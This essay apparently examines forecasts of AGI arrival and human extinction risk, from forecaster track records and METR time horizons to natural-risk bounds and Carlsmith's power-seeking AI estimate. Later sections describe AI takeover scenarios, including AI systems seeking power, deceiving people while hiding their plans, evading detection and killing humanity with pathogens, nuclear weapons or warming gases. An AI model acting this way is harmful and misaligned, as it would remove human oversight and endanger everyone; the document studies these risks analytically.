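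When AI forecasts keep moving in the same direction for years, as these have, forecasters have probably been reacting too little to each piece of news. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 50% next year should give it 50% now, because they already have the information that leads them to expect the change. Forecasts should be about as likely to rise as to fall, weighted by how far they move.

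### How the forecasts have done

AGI forecasts can be partly checked before AGI arrives, because smaller milestones come due first. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts debated long-range risks and made some short-range predictions. The institute later checked their accuracy, including on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as a gold-medal result.

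One miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen. But the experts gave this result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so anyone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should have raised the experts' chance to about 79%. Both groups had still thought the result very unlikely.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with what happened.

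| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Researchers' median, December 2024: AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel: AI scores 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
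| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first row comes from the 2024 round of Grace's survey, which had already run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The more than 1,000 researchers who took part expected AI to take about 30 years to solve important open problems, but it was doing so within two. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that problems needing a new idea would be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath.

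Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had overestimated it, though only slightly. What they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes, and both probably apply to other forecasters. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but a system that scores 4% looks almost as incapable as one that scores 2%.

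Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks prominent public predictions about AI, had resolved five by September 2026, and only the one about the olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site selects the most prominent predictions, though, and people who make bold claims in public are unlikely to be representative of forecasters.

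*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, is a fairer test because it makes many measurable claims and the project graded it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

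Todd and most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The errors were greatest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Given this record, we should move forecasts of AGI earlier. But we can't shorten every waiting time by the roughly fifteenfold error on open mathematics problems, because AGI also has to do work that is much harder to check.

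The record covers only a few years, during which progress accelerated. Over a longer period the bias is less clear. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the founders of AI in the 1950s soon promised human-level machines within a few decades, and that later predictions tended to put them about 25 years away, regardless of when the predictions were made.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

The best measure of AI's ability to do long pieces of work is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in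 March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If that continued, models would reach a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, after another 6.2 doublings, in the autumn of 2028. But measurements at this range are imprecise. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66, and she decided that her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Based on METR's November figure, her forecast may turn out to be close, although an exact comparison is impossible because the tasks changed.

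METR also tested work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works well when a computer can mark each attempt, but a computer can't quickly check a choice of research direction or a judgment about an argument. These results are a good reason to think AGI had not arrived by November 2026. They are weaker evidence that it is far away, because forecasters had also expected a long wait before AI had original ideas in mathematics.

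AI is also starting to speed up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

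This evidence makes a short wait more likely than a long one. The survey answers that Adamczewski pooled gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2103, and they date from before the progress that most forecasters underestimated. If AGI is possible and not too hard, the illustrative figures give a surviving humanity a 98% chance of building it when the wait is decades and 78% when it is many centuries. Treating the two waits as equally likely, and keeping the central values for AGI being impossible or too hard, gives an 86% chance of AGI. Giving the shorter wait a 90% probability, which seems reasonable on the evidence of late 2026, raises that to 94%. Certainty about the shorter wait would raise it only to 96%, so better forecasts of the date can't increase the estimate much further.

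## What the past record says about human extinction

Unlike AGI, extinction has no smaller milestones that forecasters can use to check their predictions. But humanity has a very long record of surviving natural dangers like asteroids, volcanoes and new diseases.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Suppose the risk of extinction from natural causes were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year. Over 200,000 years the total hazard would be 200,000/14,000, or 14.3, so the chance of surviving would be e^(−14.3), or about 6 in 10 million. Humans have survived at least that long, so if natural risk were that high, we would have been extremely lucky.

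Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to put a ceiling on the natural rate. Their baseline was a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival so far is almost certain. A rate of 1 in 87,000 makes 200,000 years of survival a tenth as likely as the baseline does, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 makes it a millionth as likely. They concluded that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. A longer record lowers both ceilings:

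| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

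An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% over a century, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%, the same as Ord's estimate for all natural risk. These figures are upper bounds, so the true risk may be far lower. The method also covers dangers that nobody has identified, since they would have killed people just as known ones would.

Extinction rates for other species provide a check. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year for a typical species. Species on the human branch of the family tree lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These rates are well below 1 in 87,000, but some are slightly above 1 in 870,000. That is a reason not to rely on the two-million-year record, which covers the survival of a whole genus, several of whose species died out during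 that time.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their ceilings with the frequency of known disasters. The closest match was volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, which by one estimate happen every 17,000 years. At that rate people have lived through about twelve of them, so a typical one can't be very likely to kill everyone. The largest eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

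### From small impacts to large ones

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids directly by working out how often objects of each size hit the Earth and what each impact would do.

Objects about 10 metres across explode in the atmosphere roughly once every ten years, and satellites detect the explosions. Astronomers count larger objects with telescopes and use their orbits to calculate the chance that each will hit Earth. The Moon's craters preserve a much longer history of impacts, as the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains.

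*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes one such calculation. In a simulation of five million objects, three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres gives 9 impacts per 100,000 years. One fewer or one more simulated hit would have changed that to 6 or 12. The result is close to estimates from as early as 1958, although astronomers have discovered many objects since then.

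Larger asteroids hit Earth less often. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates that an asteroid more than 1 kilometre wide hits every 570,000 to 660,000 years. For asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide, it cites an estimate of one impact every 31 to 62 million years.

The telescope and satellite results can be compared for asteroids 10 metres across. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model fitted to a decade of telescope observations, gives an average of 17 years between impacts, compared with about ten from the satellites. The rate in *NEOMOD 3* is only about a quarter of the satellite rate, which is a small disagreement by the standards of extinction estimates.

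To estimate the damage, NASA (2017) modelled direct destruction on land, tsunamis and global effects for each size of object, then combined them with the impact rates to get an average yearly hazard. An older calculation of this kind gave an average of a few thousand deaths a year, according to Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, although there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of that average comes from very rare impacts that would kill enormous numbers of people. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, cite a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million for an impact large enough to cause extinction.

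Astronomers can then lower the estimate by surveying near-Earth objects. Only about 1,000 of these are wider than 1 kilometre, and each one found to be on a safe orbit removes its share of the near-term risk. Human behaviour is harder to predict. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (May 2026) that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives, but not the chance that people would manage to deflect it.

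### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Any species that studies its own past, including ours, will find that it survived, whether the danger of extinction was large or small. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

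Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had earlier given a numerical example with 1,000 planets like Earth. Each has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no observer would find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can't use history to gain any confidence about the probability of events that would certainly wipe us out.

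Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had the same worry about disasters in physics, such as a particle collider setting off a change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they looked for evidence that survival would not distort. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could stop them from forming. Because the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

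Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the effect could distort their ceilings. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years and took a million years on average to develop science, the few that developed it in time would do so after about 1,000 years, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would find that their species was about 1,000 years old, whereas ours find that humanity is at least 200,000 years old. If science can arise by chance at any time, the effect raises the ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000, however slowly science tends to arise.

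These upper limits on extinction risk hold unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, and that time is almost as long as our whole past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible because human groups developed at different times. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

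Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is necessary, because life's long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. To check this, suppose the chance of a giant eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and life again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Ćirković's survivors would typically find the same if the true chance were 1 in 2, so these survivors might suspect that the higher figure is correct.

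| Evidence | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses the middle row but leaves out the top one. Including both rows gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance. We would get the same odds from a possibly biased coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, with nobody's life depending on the result.

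A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that survivors aren't entitled to use the top row, since they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who is safe from the Earth's eruptions and studies the same record. She could have found a dead planet, so she should clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence. A human who knows everything she knows about the Earth has no reason to reach a different conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that this argument depends on disputed principles about how to reason from one's own existence. But the Martian case is persuasive, and *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post by Toby Crisford, had also concluded that the simple estimate is probably fine. The dispute hardly matters for asteroids, because craters on the Moon record impacts that had no effect on whether humans survived.

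### The doomsday argument

The philosopher John Leslie's doomsday argument uses a person's place in history as evidence about the future. Unlike Gott's argument, which uses only age, it counts people and begins with a prior. Bostrom works through an example in *The Doomsday Argument*. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and we give the smaller total a 5% chance. About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century. If we are equally likely to be any of the humans who ever live, our place in the order of births is 1,000 times more probable under the smaller total. The odds for the smaller total rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, or a probability of 98%. Under that total, the remaining 140 billion people would be born within about 930 years at 150 million births a year.

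The doomsday argument depends on the self-sampling assumption, which is that we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from all the humans who will ever live. No such random draw took place. The reasoning would be correct for a numbered ball drawn at random from an urn. If the urn holds either ten balls or a million, numbered from 1, and we draw number 7, it almost certainly holds ten.

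One way to avoid the conclusion is to count our existence as evidence. We may be more likely to exist if more people ever live, which would favour the larger total by a factor of 1,000 and exactly cancel the shift. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that this reply fails, and concludes that the yearly risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%, or at least 18% a century if it stays constant. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, but not for the reasons people usually give.

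Even someone who accepts the argument needs a prior from elsewhere. In Bostrom's example, a prior of 0.1% for the smaller total would give a posterior of 50% instead of 98%. The argument also contains no information about what might kill people, so we cannot use it to distinguish a dangerous technology from a harmless one.

### Dangers with no record

The upper limits on extinction risk inferred from humanity's survival apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. People survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AGI, so their survival is not evidence about the risks these technologies pose.

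With a yearly hazard of 2.303/81, or about 1 in 35, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945. The nuclear age therefore gives a ceiling of about 1 in 35 a year, compared with 1 in 87,000 from the longer record. A hazard of 1 in 35 a year would add up to a 94% chance of extinction over a century, so this ceiling is almost useless. For AGI, the record is zero years long. The chance of surviving zero years is 100% whatever the hazard is, so this record can't rule out any level of risk.

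Some dangers are partly old and partly new, such as a natural disease that spreads by air travel. We can still use the long record to test claims about them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have raised it to at least 14 times the most cautious upper limit, or 870 times the lowest one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and we can't check it against humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

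### Animals, inventions and accidents

Other records might substitute for the missing record of human extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used different reference classes to estimate the prior probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and got results ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The highest figures come from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon afterwards. If AGI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, this might suggest a 50% chance of extinction. But Freitas-Groff also counts other intelligent species that caused no such extinctions. Averaging over the eight great ape species reduces the figure to 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species reduces it to 0.1%. Smaller animals have also done better than mammoths. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological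 annihilation* reports about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. That is under 2% of the 29,400 species it assessed, but far more than the seven or so expected at the natural rate.

The animal record also contains fewer independent cases than the number of lost megafauna species would imply, because those extinctions all followed from the spread of humans. Another difference is that people can at least try to design AGI to be safe, whereas mammoths did not design humans. The comparison does show that a more capable species can wipe out others without intending to, but we can't use it to estimate how often to expect this.

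Past inventions are another substitute. People have feared that several would end humanity, and none has. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After n threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, the chance that the next one does is 0.5/(n + 1), which is 6% if we count seven such inventions and 0.6% if we count eighty. A clean record this short is also weak evidence. Even if each invention had almost a 50% chance of killing everyone, there would be a 1% chance of surviving seven.

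Accident records are more detailed, but they cover only events far less severe than extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, started with an assessment that put the yearly chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They multiplied it by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". The result was a yearly risk of between 16 and 800 in a billion. Better accident statistics would narrow that range, but they would not help estimate how many such pandemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. AI has an accident record too, but as titotal notes, it covers current systems, and people are mainly worried about future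 ones.

### Curves extended to everyone alive

A more ambitious method is to fit a curve to the death tolls of smaller disasters and extend it to the whole human population. Terrorism has some of the best data. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the tolls fit a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

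(x/10)^(−(α − 1))

The tail exponent α controls how quickly larger attacks become rarer. The best fit was 2.4, give or take 0.1, which means attacks with ten times the deaths are about 25 times rarer. Clauset and Woodard found that the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was not a freak event, since the chance of at least one attack that deadly during the period was between 11% and 35%.

They did not extend the curve to extinction, but titotal did, to show why nobody should trust the result. The calculation is short. At the 2007 level there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and about 8.3% of attacks kill ten people or more, which makes roughly 8,270 severe attacks in fifty years. With an exponent of 2.4, each has a chance of (800 million)^(−1.4), or about 3.4 in 10 trillion, of killing all 8 billion people. Multiplying the two gives about 3 in a billion over fifty years, the same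 as titotal's figure. Other exponents give very different answers:

| Tail exponent α | Chance that an attack kills 8 billion people within fifty years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 97,000 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 45 million |
| 2.4 | 1 in 350 million |
| 2.5 | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| 3.0 | 1 in 77 trillion |

Raising or lowering the exponent by 0.1, the fit's margin of error, changes the answer about eightfold. According to titotal, the exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period of the data, and across that range the answer changes by a factor of about 20 trillion.

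The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Clauset and Woodard found that two other standard curves fit the attacks about as well as the power law. The probability of an attack with 2,749 deaths varied by a factor of about three between the curves. titotal estimates that even a slight downward bend in the curve would cut the probability of 8 billion deaths a thousandfold or more.

Extrapolation is safer for asteroids because telescopes can count the large ones and the same physics governs impacts of every size. An attack that killed billions would need weapons very different from the guns and bombs used in most of the 13,274 attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a separate curve for attacks with biological and chemical weapons, where large tolls are relatively more common. At one attack a year, this curve gives a yearly chance of about 14 in a million that an attack kills more than 5 billion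 people, while the curve for all terrorism gives about 1 in 10 billion. Taken literally, biological and chemical attacks would be more than 100,000 times as likely to kill that many people as all terrorist attacks, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their extrapolation naive and warned that it left out new technology, the main source of future risk.

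Death tolls also provide little evidence about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to reach almost everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. European diseases killed about 98% of the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America, but some survived. A power law does not account for this difficulty. With an exponent of 2.4, it implies that an attack that killed at least 7.9 billion people would have a 98% chance of killing at least 8 billion.

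## Building an extinction estimate from scenarios

No record of past deaths covers extinction by AI, so many forecasters start from a scenario instead. They break the outcome into steps, estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(all steps happen) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × ...

The rule itself is exact. Mistakes come from the choice of steps and from the probabilities people give them.

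### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely it is that AI systems outside human control will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

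| Premise, given the ones above it | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
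| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the third premise, he expected it to be hard to make systems fully safe, because developers select them for good results without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he thought that ordinary testing would reveal many problems, and that developers might have decades to solve them. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still manage to stop the systems responsible.

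Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high values for the premises, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Evidence since then is most relevant to the first premise. Raising its probability to 95%, which seems reasonable now that people disagree about whether AGI already exists, would increase the original 5.1% estimate to 7.5%.

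His estimate covers existential catastrophe, not only extinction. If half of these catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 2.6%. He also left out disasters in which people misuse AI they control.

### Why long chains give low numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the same method to AGI and got a far lower probability than most forecasters. They set a high bar, requiring that by 2043 AI be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that companies be using it on a large scale.

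| Step, given the ones above it | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
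| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Only the third step looks very unlikely, but ten steps with a 58% chance each would give the same result. For the product to reach 50%, each step would need a chance of about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

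They considered two ways their method could be unfair. They might have missed other routes to AGI, or they might have given each step the chance it has today instead of its chance once the earlier steps have happened. They believed they had avoided both problems. To avoid the second, for example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world of 2023, but also face a higher risk of war.

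The second mistake is hard to avoid. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the final estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

The effect can be large. Suppose a project has four steps and is equally likely to be well run, which gives every step a 90% chance of success, or badly run, which gives every step a 10% chance. Before the project starts, each step has a 50% chance of success. If the first step succeeds, the project is probably well run, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the successes continue, the third and fourth steps have chances of 89% and 90%. The chance that all four succeed is therefore 33%, more than five times the 6% we would get by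 multiplying 50% by itself four times.

The technical steps to AGI may be linked in a similar way. AI that could do the intellectual work of chip designers and roboticists would presumably help make chips and robots cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this help to be limited, partly because the energy efficiency of chips is already close to physical limits. Progress since 2023 has made their first two steps much more likely, but raising each one's probability to 95% increases their overall estimate only to 1.5%, because so many other steps remain.

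Using a short chain of steps is also risky because, as Carlsmith points out, someone who estimates the final outcome directly may overlook how many separate things have to happen first.

Even if the 0.4% estimate were right, it would be weak evidence about whether a surviving humanity ever builds AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included war, regulation, pandemics and depressions because these could delay AGI past 2043, but without that deadline, most of their obstacles would only be delays. They also thought AGI was possible and likely.

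### Why lists of escapes give high numbers

Another approach is to list the ways humanity could survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four in *AI Survival Stories*, which considers survival over a few thousand years. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, or people could ban it before then. If AI did become that powerful, its goals might lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with harmful goals.

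Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By "destroyed", Cappelen and colleagues mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They calculate the risk for several imaginary forecasters, who each give every escape a chance of working if the earlier ones have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
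|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four escapes is 90% likely to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. The strong optimist's risk is about 6,600 times lower, or 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives technical barriers and bans a combined 80% chance of working must also give safe goals and oversight a combined 75% chance to keep the risk down to 5%.

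The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because an escape fails exactly when the matching step towards disaster happens. But the two lists require different evidence. People reading a list of steps may doubt that disaster will happen, whereas with a list of escapes they may doubt that anything will prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues chose to list escapes partly so that sceptics would have to explain how humanity will survive.

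Suppose a cautious person never gives a speculative claim more than a 30% chance. If we show them four steps that must all happen for a disaster to occur, they give each one 30%, and the estimated risk is 0.8%. If we show them the four matching escapes instead, they give each one 30%, so each has a 70% chance of failing, and the estimated risk is 24%. The wording alone makes the estimate 30 times higher. Splitting the disaster into six steps would reduce the 0.8% estimate to 0.07%.

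Adding escapes to the list also lowers the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete. If a fifth escape had a 20% chance of working, the pessimist's estimate would fall from 66% to 52%.

Carlsmith tested his estimate by reducing the six premises to three, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and by rewriting both versions as reasons why humanity would be fine. The risk came out at about 5% each time. He chose the probabilities so that the versions would agree, so the match doesn't confirm the 5%, but the exercise can expose inconsistent beliefs. The cautious person in the example would discover that they had given a step and its opposite 30% each, when the two chances have to add up to 100%.

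### Whether losing control would kill everyone

To turn any of these figures into a probability of extinction, we need to know how likely it is that nobody would survive. In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate engineering. They set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

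The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected. AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

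The clearest threat came from gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND researchers called this a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, but were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

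To succeed by any of these methods, AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its plans, and a way to keep running without human help. Vermeer and his colleagues asked only whether AI could succeed. They did not estimate how likely it was to try, and they doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were useful for policy. They also considered each method mostly on its own, although they recognised that an attacker could combine them. For example, a pathogen would not have to kill almost everyone if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres.

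The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods, or kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, for example, had 9 million people when it surrendered in 1940, after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control of the world could take as long as it needed to kill the rest.

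This is a good objection to using RAND's results as the chance of extinction after a takeover, because two of the main obstacles to extinction, secrecy and survivors in hiding, matter much less if people can no longer resist. Extinction would then depend more on whether the AI had any reason to kill everyone. The results are better evidence that extinction would not happen suddenly, at least by these methods.

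Vermeer also wrote that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but other routes to extinction might. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, do almost all the work and become the main consumers. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears and most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

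This is an example of the first of five categories, which depend on who, if anyone, intended to kill:

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people for land and food |
| A state | Automated drone forces retaliate against each other until almost everyone is dead |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip |
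| An individual or small group | People who enjoy simulated atrocities come to want a real one |
| AI | An AI system decides to kill humanity |

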